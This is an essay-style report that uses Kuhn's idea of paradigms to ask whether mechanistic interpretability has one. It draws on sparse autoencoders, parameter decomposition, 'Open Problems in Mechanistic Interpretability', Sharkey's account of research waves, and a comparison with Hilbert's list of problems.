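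A researcher who looks at the first latent's top examples will see only words that start with S and will probably label it "starts with S". But the latent misses all 10 occurrences of "snake" among the 100 words. The usual scores don't reveal this fault, because B reconstructs the words as well as A and is sparser. The fault would be more serious if someone relied on a latent to detect deception and it missed one kind.

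"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" mentions two related problems. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, perhaps one for nouns that start with S and another for verbs. In *composition*, a single latent stands for a combination of separate features, as happened to the activations (3, 4) earlier in this report. The paper suggests that researchers could instead look for the shortest complete description of the activations, but acknowledges that there may be no simple substitute for interpretability that is good enough.

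#### Directions, shapes and weights

SAEs also depend on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their directions together, and that a concept's intensity is how far the activations go along its direction. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" says that the strong version, in which every concept works this way, is false for some models, but it accepts the weaker version, in which some concepts do. Part of the evidence it gives for the weaker version is that SAEs find latents that people can interpret, so the method and the hypothesis partly support each other.

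Even if each feature is a direction, the arrangement of the directions may matter. An SAE treats them as an unordered collection, so it would not show that the directions for numbers lie along a helix. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" suggests that this may be manageable if researchers only need to know which features are close to each other, but could be a fundamental problem if they need to know how all the features are arranged.

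Another objection is that a network's mechanisms are in its weights, and activations are what those mechanisms work on. An SAE shows what goes into a layer and what comes out, but researchers still have to work out what the layer did. Some of the authors are trying to decompose the weights directly.

The latents also depend on the text used for training. In one study, SAEs trained on ordinary text had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats did. This is awkward for a tool that was supposed to find a model's fundamental units, though it would be easy to accept in an ordinary statistical tool. But Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that identified acceptable English sentences more accurately than the official labels in a standard test set. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" cites this as a success, but says that more often no small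 set of latents matches a useful concept.

#### No definition of a feature

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" acknowledges that there is no satisfactory formal definition of the features SAEs are supposed to find, and leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or only useful. If it's only useful, there may be better ways to decompose a network.

The lack of a definition of "feature" affects how people judge the tool, though Kuhn would not have worried about a missing definition alone. Absorption is a fault only if "starts with S" was a feature of the model. The paper notes that people debate whether splitting is a problem, and a definition would do much to settle the question. A dictionary with separate latents for French prose and French poetry may have broken up one feature or correctly found two.

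### Applications and institutions

The second part of the paper covers how much understanding each application needs. Some need very little. For example, a method that only finds correlations may fail to distinguish a feature that recognises deception from one that causes it, but if it flags both, it still catches the one that causes it. According to the paper, developers could probably already use a model's internals in safety tests, and interpretability has its clearest advantage there because most other machine learning research is about changing what a model does.

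Other applications need much more. To show that a model cannot help anyone make biological weapons, researchers might list all of its components and check that none is relevant. The descriptions could be rough, but the list would have to be complete. Proving mathematically that a model behaves safely on every input would be harder still. Researchers have proved limits on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, "albeit with great difficulty."

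Interpretability may also help people learn about the world. Researchers have extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing AI system, and taught them to top grandmasters. This is unusually good evidence of understanding, because people outside the field could use the result.

In the last part, the authors acknowledge that interpretability has produced few tools that make the most advanced AI systems safer in practice. They consider "the absence of paradigmatic clarity" a major reason, meaning that researchers lack good answers about which goals to pursue, how to grade success and how to define interpretability. Elsewhere, they write of the "SDL paradigm", meaning sparse dictionary learning. So they use "paradigm" both for one family of methods and for something they think the whole field lacks. Both uses fit Kuhn's postscript, which allows each school in an immature field to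 have its own paradigm.

They also worry about how other people use the field's results. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem in AI. The paper's authors, several of whom work for companies that do interpretability research, call this false. They add that such companies publish selectively and often have a financial interest in what the research seems to show.

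### Where the authors disagree

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* records a disagreement between its own authors most clearly in a single sentence about *subspace patching*, in which researchers replace only the part of an activation that lies along certain directions. Nanda had worked on a paper arguing that this can create an illusion, because the new activation may change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Geiger worked on a reply disputing this. The sentence cites the two papers side by side, as a finding and an objection to it, and readers would have to check the references to learn that people on both sides co-wrote *Open Problems*. The paper offers no test that would decide between them.

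Elsewhere, the paper describes disagreements without naming who holds each view. One passage contrasts the view that understanding is valuable in itself with the view that it is pointless without a practical use. The authors attribute the criticisms to "some" and do not say which of these views they each hold.

The definition of understanding hides a larger disagreement. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour "or to accomplish other practical goals". Gao could accept the first half of this definition, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind could accept the second. The two sides argued in December 2025, largely over which half should come first. The paper's conclusion recommends pursuing scientific and engineering goals together, which leaves open how much effort to give each.

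The authors are also ambivalent about comparing interpretability with simpler methods. In the part on validation, they warn that researchers who never show that their methods can compete with the alternatives may develop methods that work only in easy cases. Near the end, they say interpretability need not always beat the alternatives, since it may have other advantages or catch up later. These statements are compatible, but a reader could cite the first to defend Google DeepMind's practical tests of SAEs and the second to dismiss them.

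### Ten problems, sorted

The table below sorts ten of the paper's problems by Kuhn's two requirements for a puzzle, which are an agreed test of success and some reason to expect that accepted methods will meet it. The classification is this report's own, not the paper's. The problems come from different parts of the paper, so the totals don't measure how common each kind is.

| Problem | Classification | Reason |
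|---|---|---|
| Estimate the effects of activation patching without running every patch | Puzzle | Running the patch gives the right answer |
| Recover the algorithm from a network that somebody built to run a known program | Puzzle | The program is the answer |
| Train probes that still work on unfamiliar data | Puzzle | Accuracy on a new kind of data measures success |
| Apply existing methods to models other than transformers | Puzzle | Researchers can repeat a known experiment with the same test |
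| Reduce the reconstruction error of SAEs | Puzzle, with reservations | The model's loss of performance is easy to measure |
| Prove that a large AI system will behave safely | Neither | A proof would be a clear test, but current methods are far from providing one |
| Define a feature | Dispute about foundations | People disagree about the cases that a definition should cover |
| Measure how faithful a circuit is | Dispute about foundations | The score depends on choices that no accepted theory settles |
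| Find out whether different networks learn the same features | Dispute about foundations | Researchers first need a rule for when two features are the same |
| Decide how to grade interpretability research | Dispute about foundations | The authors report opposing views of what the research is for |

The first two are the safest choices. Patching is slow but gives a definite result, so anyone can check a faster method against it on a small model. In the second problem, researchers write a short program and convert it into a network's weights, then see whether a colleague's method can recover the program. Such networks may not resemble trained ones, which would make the puzzle less important, though it would still be a puzzle.

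Researchers have already made progress on the fourth problem by repeating causal tracing and the search for the IOI circuit on *state space models*, which process text without a transformer's attention. According to the paper, nearly all of the field's results come from three families of models, so a lot of this work remains. This work is also the closest thing in the paper to Nanda's advice to repeat a known result with something changed.

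The fifth problem is in the first group because researchers routinely compare SAEs of the same size and sparsity without settling what a feature is. A reader could easily move it to the other group, though. Researchers agree on the test, but a dictionary with one latent for every piece of data would pass it and explain nothing. They therefore have to decide how large and how sparse a dictionary may be, and that depends on what they think a feature is.

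Universality could move the other way. Someone who accepts a simple rule, such as counting two features as the same if they respond to the same inputs, could treat it as an ordinary empirical question. Others might also require the features to have the same effects, and a pair of networks could then pass one test and fail the other. The circuit problem is harder to move because researchers already have several precise measures and disagree about which to trust.

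The proof of safety belongs with curing cancer in Kuhn's scheme. The problem is urgent and everyone would recognise success, but nobody can guarantee that a solution exists. The authors are unsure how much of what a large network does could be written as readable code, or how long that code would be.

In three of the five puzzles, researchers can get the right answer from another source, such as a slow calculation, a program or a set of labels, but they have no such source for most questions about a trained language model.

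### Changes since January 2025

The September version of the paper adds an acknowledgement, absent in January, that the field may never completely reverse engineer a large network, because its parts may be too complicated or too numerous to use even if researchers find them. The conclusion now qualifies the field's ambitious goals with "if they can be achieved". A new sentence calls on researchers to explore "very different approaches" to decomposition that avoid many of the faults of SAEs. The first example it cites, a way to decompose weights, comes from a team that included Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Stefan Heimersheim, all among the paper's 29 authors.

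The changes are small, but they matter for Kuhn's test. The January version described complete reverse engineering as a very hard problem, while the September version described it as a problem that might have no solution. A community can still work on such a problem, but it can't promise newcomers that skill will be enough to solve it.

Researchers have since made progress on several of the listed problems but have not completely solved any. The September version credits *Circuit Tracing* with some progress on representations spread over several layers. *Open Problems* also says it is unclear how to apply SAEs to representations spread over several attention heads, and Neuronpedia's newer graphs address part of that problem. The paper calls for models that are easier to interpret by design and still perform well. Gao's specially trained models are a step towards this, but they don't show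 how to interpret the models that companies already use. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of the safety tests the paper describes.

The 2026 *Sanity Checks* study comes closest to turning one of the disputes into a puzzle, because its researchers could determine whether an SAE had found the features in their artificial data. But they could do so only because they had put the features there themselves, and nobody can yet check whether a language model's features are of the same kind.

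## Whether such documents can show that a field has a paradigm

In June 2025, five months after *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* first appeared, Sharkey (2025), who had managed that project, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that interpretability has always had a paradigm. He based the blog post on a talk he had given at Google DeepMind, and warned readers that it was vague and to some extent subjective. The replies contain many of the arguments against his view.

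### A paradigm inherited from neuroscience

Sharkey defines a paradigm as a set of concepts, methods and standards for judging contributions. This definition is close to Kuhn's broad sense of the word and doesn't mention exemplars. He thinks interpretability researchers took almost all of their concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and *connectionism*, the older study of thought as the work of many simple connected units.

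Neuroscientists and connectionists already believed that networks represent things, that one representation can involve many neurons, and that several representations can be superimposed. They had similar methods too. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied single neurons in a cat's visual system by finding what made them fire, much as interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most activate a component. Neuroscientists also burn, cool or stimulate parts of a brain to see what changes, which is the principle behind activation patching. The two fields reward similar discoveries, such as the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron that neuroscientists reported in 2005 and the "Donald Trump" neuron that AI researchers reported in 2021.

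Sharkey doesn't think this is a good paradigm to have inherited, because brains are hard to experiment on and computational neuroscience has made rather little progress. But he argues that researchers can have a paradigm even if they are unhappy with it. He also concedes that the answer depends on how the field is classified. As a branch of machine learning, interpretability "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", since its researchers have had to fight for recognition and are still establishing a shared set of facts and practices. He prefers the comparison with neuroscience partly because of his route into the field.

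The curve detectors in "Zoom In" are good evidence for his view, even in Kuhn's narrow sense. Each responds to curves at a particular angle, and anyone who knew Hubel and Wiesel's work on neurons that respond to lines at particular angles would have seen the resemblance. It is harder to name a neuroscience experiment whose findings resemble induction heads or the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in this way.

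The teaching documents don't help him much either. Apart from two papers on language models and the brain at Berkeley, the exercises and reading lists described above contain very little neuroscience. That isn't decisive, because Kuhn thought textbooks routinely hide where ideas came from. But students who learn from induction heads and never study Hubel and Wiesel have inherited only a vocabulary and some methods from neuroscience, and their exemplars come from elsewhere.

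One commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, who has a background in neuroscience, doubted that interpretability inherited its ideas and methods from that field. The commenter thought it a stretch to credit the theoretical ideas to neuroscience alone, because they date from decades when AI, psychology and neuroscience were much less separate. Some of the shared methods also seemed too general to show a common origin. Scientists in almost every field turn something up or down to see what happens, and interpretability researchers would surely have thought of disabling neurons without help. *Dimensionality reduction*, which compresses many measurements into a few so that people can plot them, seemed to the commenter a more specific parallel.

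### Two waves and a crisis

Within this larger paradigm, Sharkey describes two smaller ones, which he calls *waves*. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021. Many people in machine learning doubted that deep networks contained anything intelligible, so simply finding and documenting some structure was a contribution. The first wave had trouble with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

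The second wave began around 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, which offered an explanation for such neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) soon followed, and researchers turned from single neurons to learned directions. Neuroscientists were already using similar methods in the 1990s.

This history counts against the claim that interpretability inherited its paradigm from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had known about neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998, under the name *mixed selectivity*. Sharkey calls it a "curious deviation" that interpretability researchers had not absorbed this idea. If missing a standard idea from neuroscience could cause a crisis in interpretability, its researchers can't have taken over the whole paradigm.

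Sharkey thinks the second wave entered its own crisis in 2025. Most of the anomalies he lists are faults of SAEs that the paper on open problems had also described, such as absorption and the lack of a definition of a feature. He adds that researchers have separate remedies for representations that span several layers and those that span several attention heads, and the remedies don't fit together. He was finally convinced when Smith and colleagues found that SAE probes were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent. He acknowledges that some researchers still make good progress with second-wave methods.

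Kuhn expected researchers in a crisis to argue about fundamentals and turn to philosophy. The essay *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* treats Sharkey's own post as an example, because he clarifies the concept of a feature and questions assumptions that others had inherited. But Kuhn saw the same arguments in fields that had never had a paradigm. To tell a crisis from a pre-paradigmatic period, one has to check whether there was an earlier time when researchers solved puzzles without questioning the field's foundations.

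Interpretability may have had a short period of normal science with SAEs. After researchers noticed *shrinkage*, the tendency of SAEs to underestimate how strongly a feature is present, several teams designed new SAEs to correct it. They agreed on the fault and could measure whether they had reduced it. But SAEs had only become popular in 2023, and by March 2025 Nanda's team was already putting less work into them.

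### Parameter decomposition

Sharkey hopes that a third wave might come from *parameter decomposition*, which he helped develop. This method splits up a network's parameters, mostly weights, which are numbers set in training and then fixed. SAEs instead split up activations, which change with every input. The first version, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), starts from the observation that the weights already carry out all of the network's computation, so its mechanisms should be somewhere in them.

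Researchers look for pieces that add up to the original weights, and want the network to need as few of them as possible on any one input. Suppose a layer doubles two numbers, so that it turns (1, 0) into (2, 0). Its weights form a small matrix, which can be split in at least two ways (a semicolon starts a new row):

Split A: [2 0; 0 2] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 2]

Split B: [2 0; 0 2] = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1]

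Given (1, 0), the first piece of split A produces (2, 0) and the second produces nothing, so we can drop the second. The pieces of split B produce (1, 1) and (1, −1), and we need both to get (2, 0). A is the better description if most inputs contain only one non-zero number, while B is better if most inputs look like (1, 1) or (1, −1), because then only one of its pieces is active at a time. The best split therefore depends on the data, as it does for an SAE, but the pieces must always add up to the same weights.

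In a language model, researchers train a second network to estimate how important each piece is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. They then multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays at full strength whatever r is. A piece with g = 0 may end up at any strength, and training penalises any resulting change in the model's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the second version of the method, chooses r at random. The first version had relied on attribution methods, which are often a poor guide to what a network actually uses.

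Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that searches for the most damaging values of r. Suppose somebody uses split B in the example and wrongly claims that the second piece is unimportant for (1, 0). The output becomes (1 + r, 1 − r) when it should be (2, 0). The squared error averages 2/3 with random values of r, but an adversary would choose r = 0, which raises the error to 2. The difference can be much larger in a network with thousands of pieces, because random changes tend to cancel out, while an adversary can make them add up.

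Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 Small. Many of the pieces they found in the attention layers spanned several heads, and people could interpret most of those they examined. They found less feature splitting than with transcoders. They also edited one piece by hand to change which emoticons the model predicted.

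These results answer part of Sharkey's 2025 complaint that the method was not yet scalable or robust enough, but robustness is still a problem. Bushnaq and colleagues had an adversary search for a damaging combination of changes to pieces that were supposed to be unimportant. They then measured how much the altered model's predictions differed from the original's, with 0 meaning identical. The difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

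Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness. Unused parts of a network may each add a little noise to the output, and an adversary could remove all the parts that lower the output while keeping those that raise it. A strict test would then reject a sensible description. They have no fully satisfying answer to how strict the test should be, and suggest deciding by what people want to do with the decomposition. This is much like the unresolved question of how to score a circuit's faithfulness.

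A commenter on the online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every word. The method relies on some pieces of the model being idle some of the time.

### Objections from Shai, Tan and others

Adam Shai agreed with much of Sharkey's post but could not see why parameter decomposition would be a new paradigm. He copied out Sharkey's argument for it, replaced "Parameter" with "Activation", and found that most of it still worked. He asked why splitting parameters into parts is so different if the existing paradigm consists of splitting activations. Sharkey replied that he had not called the method a paradigm, or even a wave. He expected it to resemble second-wave ideas because he and his colleagues had designed it to solve the problems with those ideas.

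Another commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* raised a more specific version of Shai's objection, that researchers might explain many small pieces of the weights and be left with one large piece that nobody understands, just as SAEs leave an unexplained error. The 2026 version partly answers this. It puts whatever is left over into a separate piece and trains the decomposition so that the model should work without it, whereas an attribution graph has to keep its error nodes to match the model's output. Despite this difference, researchers on both sides still test a part by removing it and look for descriptions with few active parts. Kuhn would probably have seen two competing ways of solving the same puzzle.

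Shai also asked what a typical researcher should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm rather than none. Sharkey wasn't sure the distinction affected anyone's work. He thought more knowledge of neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount.

Tan (2024), in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, had approached the question differently a year earlier. He wanted a paradigm to explain the existing data well, apply to many apparently different cases, and provide something for later work to build on. He described his post as quick and unpolished, and gave three candidates these scores out of 5:

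| Candidate | Explains the data | Generality | Use for later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 framework for transformers | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| The linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The superposition hypothesis | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Tan thought the 2021 framework was a great paradigm at the wrong level. He compared it to a complete account of an organism's chemistry, from which a biologist couldn't tell whether the organism had goals. His main complaint about the linear representation hypothesis was that it explains successes afterwards but predicts little. A researcher who fails to find a concept's direction can blame the data or the model and keep the hypothesis. Researchers do observe polysemantic neurons, but superposition is only one possible explanation for them.

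None of Tan's three conditions concerns how many researchers share an idea. He was judging whether the ideas were good enough, while Sharkey asked whether the field had shared ideas at all, so they can both be right. The commenter TsviBT asked what to call a field with no satisfactory paradigm for its most important problems. Someone who linked to Tan's post as their own earlier writing suggested saying that interpretability "lacks good paradigms". TsviBT wanted a single word for such fields, because people might need to organise research differently in them.

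The strongest complaint about Sharkey's history came from a commenter who said it left out almost all explainable AI research by people outside the AI safety community. Those researchers had already discussed many of the weaknesses that interpretability researchers later ran into, and the commenter was not surprised that SAEs failed. A second commenter gave an example of the missing work, a 2021 method that explains a language model's prediction by matching it to labelled training examples.

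This criticism also matters for Kuhn's question. A wider boundary brings in people who explain predictions with training examples or highlighted inputs and have never looked for a circuit, so the field then has more rival approaches and fewer shared exemplars. Sharkey's concession about machine learning has the same source. Most of the documents examined in this report come from people who call their own work "mechanistic", so they are bound to make the field look more unified than a sample of all explainability research would.

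### Disputed definitions

Kuhn thought scientists could share an exemplar without agreeing on rules or definitions, so interpretability could have a paradigm even though its researchers haven't agreed on a definition of "feature". Biologists still disagree about how to define a species, but this rarely stops them from recognising good work on one.

Sharkey is more concerned than Kuhn about the missing definition of a feature, and suspects that many of the field's conceptual problems follow from it. The best way to decide between them is to look at particular cases. Researchers can find induction heads in a new model without settling what a feature is, because they agree on the behaviour to look for. To identify absorption, however, they have to say whether an SAE has missed something, and for that they first need to know which features the model has.

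Kuhn's defence therefore works for part of the canon. It applies to results that researchers can recognise without a definition, such as induction heads, but not to SAEs, because people can't compare SAE solutions until they settle the disputed concept.

Some of the disagreement is about goals, and agreeing on a definition of "feature" would not resolve it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes natural language autoencoders, the technique that MIT's course teaches for describing activations in words, on the grounds that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description and that the system may invent thoughts the model never had. Someone who wants useful warnings could accept these faults if the descriptions were right often enough, but someone who wants to understand the mechanism could not.

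### Settled fields also list unsolved problems

Open-problem papers are meant to describe what is unsolved, so they can easily give too gloomy a picture of interpretability. Mathematics already had exemplars in 1900, when David Hilbert drew up his list of 23 open problems.

Hilbert's third problem was, in effect, whether two flat-sided solids of equal volume can always be cut into a finite number of pieces that fit together to make each other. His student Max Dehn soon proved that they can't. Dehn found a quantity, calculated from a solid's edge lengths and angles, that stays the same however the solid is cut and reassembled. This quantity differs between a cube and a regular tetrahedron (a pyramid with four identical triangular faces) of equal volume, so neither can be cut up and reassembled into the other. Mathematicians knew what a solution would look like before anyone had found one,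 and they recognised Dehn's proof as a solution.

Some of Hilbert's other problems were less clear. He wanted a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction, and people still disagree about whether later results settle this. He also wanted mathematicians to axiomatize parts of physics, which is closer to a research programme than a puzzle. A field can evidently function with some problems this unclear.

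The kind of problem on a list matters more than the existence of the list. Four of the ten interpretability problems sorted in the previous section were disputes about foundations, including how to measure a circuit's faithfulness and how to grade the research. Hilbert didn't need to add a problem about what would count as a solution to his third. Mathematicians soon disagreed about which kinds of proof to accept, but they could still use most of the same theorems. Interpretability researchers are in a weaker position because they disagree about the tests they use to check their best-known results.

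This comparison also has a weakness, because someone else could sort the interpretability problems differently. But making the comparison requires reading the entries. Counting open problems alone would wrongly suggest that mathematics was in serious trouble in Hilbert's time.

### The same people wrote many of the documents

A small number of people wrote, taught or supplied much of the material in this report's documents, so the documents are not fully independent evidence of a canon. The table lists three researchers from different parts of this account, then five others who recur.

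| Person | Research | Agendas and reviews | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | The 2021 framework, modular addition | 200 problems, *Open Problems*, part of the 2025 circuits review, the pragmatic vision | Tutorials behind ARENA exercises, guest lecture at Stanford |
| Arthur Conmy | The IOI circuit, automated circuit discovery | *Open Problems* | His work is taught at ARENA, Northeastern and Tel Aviv |
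| Callum McDougall | The 2025 test of SAEs by Smith and colleagues | Monthly algorithmic problems | Founded ARENA and writes its exercises |
| Lee Sharkey | Early work on SAEs, parameter decomposition | *Open Problems*, the post on waves | Mentors researchers in the MATS training programme |
| Jack Lindsey | Attribution graphs | *Open Problems*, the 2025 circuits review | Guest lecture at Stanford |
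| David Bau | ROME, function vectors | *Open Problems* | Northeastern course, guest lecture at Stanford |
| Mor Geva | MLP layers as memories | *Open Problems*, the review by Barez and colleagues | Tel Aviv course |
| Atticus Geiger | Causal abstraction | *Open Problems* | Stanford course |

Seven of these eight people co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which has 29 authors. The people in the table were chosen because they recur, so it can't show how common such overlaps are in the field, but it does show how one person can influence several documents. Nanda, for example, has worked on founding research, a list of problems, the material behind a course and the 2025 agenda. If all four treat induction heads as important, those are not four independent judgements.

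Suppose ten documents include a result, and each had an even chance of including it even if it were not part of a canon. If their authors chose independently, the chance that all ten would include it is 1 in 1,024. If eight of them copied the other two, the chance is 1 in 4, so the agreement is little evidence that the result is part of a canon.

The best reply is that Kuhn expected the members of a specialty to share drafts and teach one another's results. Physicists learned about falling bodies from textbooks by other physicists, and nobody would conclude from this that physics lacks a paradigm. Exemplars are supposed to spread by teaching, so a field with a paradigm should show some copying.

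Supporters of the second wave and of the possible third one evidently read and discuss each other's work. In the acknowledgements of the latest paper on parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues thank Chris Olah for extended correspondence, and Joshua Batson and Emmanuel Ameisen, both of Anthropic, for detailed technical engagement. Ameisen led the work on attribution graphs, one of the methods Bushnaq's group hopes to improve on.

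This shows that there is a community, which is where Kuhn said one should start. To find out whether its members also share exemplars, it helps to look at people less closely involved. Will Fithian and Wes Holliday, a statistician and a philosopher who helped organise the Berkeley reading group, are not in the table. They chose "Zoom In" and ROME, but neither the IOI circuit nor the 2021 framework. They were not wholly independent, because they recommend the 29-author paper as a source of project ideas. One course can't settle the question, but their choices are better evidence of how far the canon extends than another set of exercises based on ARENA's notebooks would be.

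### Did Kuhn make a claim that evidence can test?

The philosopher Vasso Kindi raises a more basic difficulty in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model* (2015). She was replying to philosophers who disagreed about whether history supports Kuhn's claim that successive paradigms are *incommensurable*, meaning that they lack a common measure. She thinks they were wrong to look for historical support because, in her view, Kuhn was not offering an empirical hypothesis that cases of smooth progress could refute or cases of upheaval confirm.

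She bases this on how Kuhn argued. He gave reasons why new theories must replace old ones, rather than only counting examples to show that they usually do. An anomaly should not happen under the old paradigm but is an ordinary case under the new one, so the new theory can't follow logically from the old one. Sharkey's first crisis fits this pattern well. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars was a problem for people who expected each neuron to have one meaning, but the superposition hypothesis predicts such neurons.

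Kuhn's other argument was that overcautious scientists, who trust a theory only where somebody has already tested it, would run out of puzzles. He called this virtually a tautology. Kindi also cites his later remark that he could have derived many of his main conclusions from first principles, and his warning that people who want to confirm a theory can always find history that supports it. She concludes that his model is a way of noticing discontinuities that the usual story of steady progress hides.

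If she is right, a list of exemplars, puzzles and crises is not a hypothesis about interpretability that a syllabus could prove. A reader who uses Kuhn's framework will tend to see waves, but somebody else could describe the years from "Zoom In" to parameter decomposition as a gradual improvement in how researchers divide up a network. Sharkey's own comment that the question is largely subjective also fits this interpretation.

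But people can still need evidence to apply a model, even when they aren't testing it. A surveyor has to measure a field to find out whether it is a triangle, though the measurements don't test the geometry of triangles. Kuhn seems to have thought the same about his own terms. Kindi reports that Kuhn would not say offhand whether an episode counted as normal science or a revolution, because he thought the question needed historical research.

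Historians asking whether a field has a paradigm would want to know much that isn't in a syllabus or a list of problems, such as what researchers do when an experiment fails, which results they rely on without checking, and whether referees from rival groups accept the same paper. Teaching documents show which examples newcomers work through, but they are less useful for showing how those people later behave as researchers, which is mostly what Kuhn's account of normal science is about.
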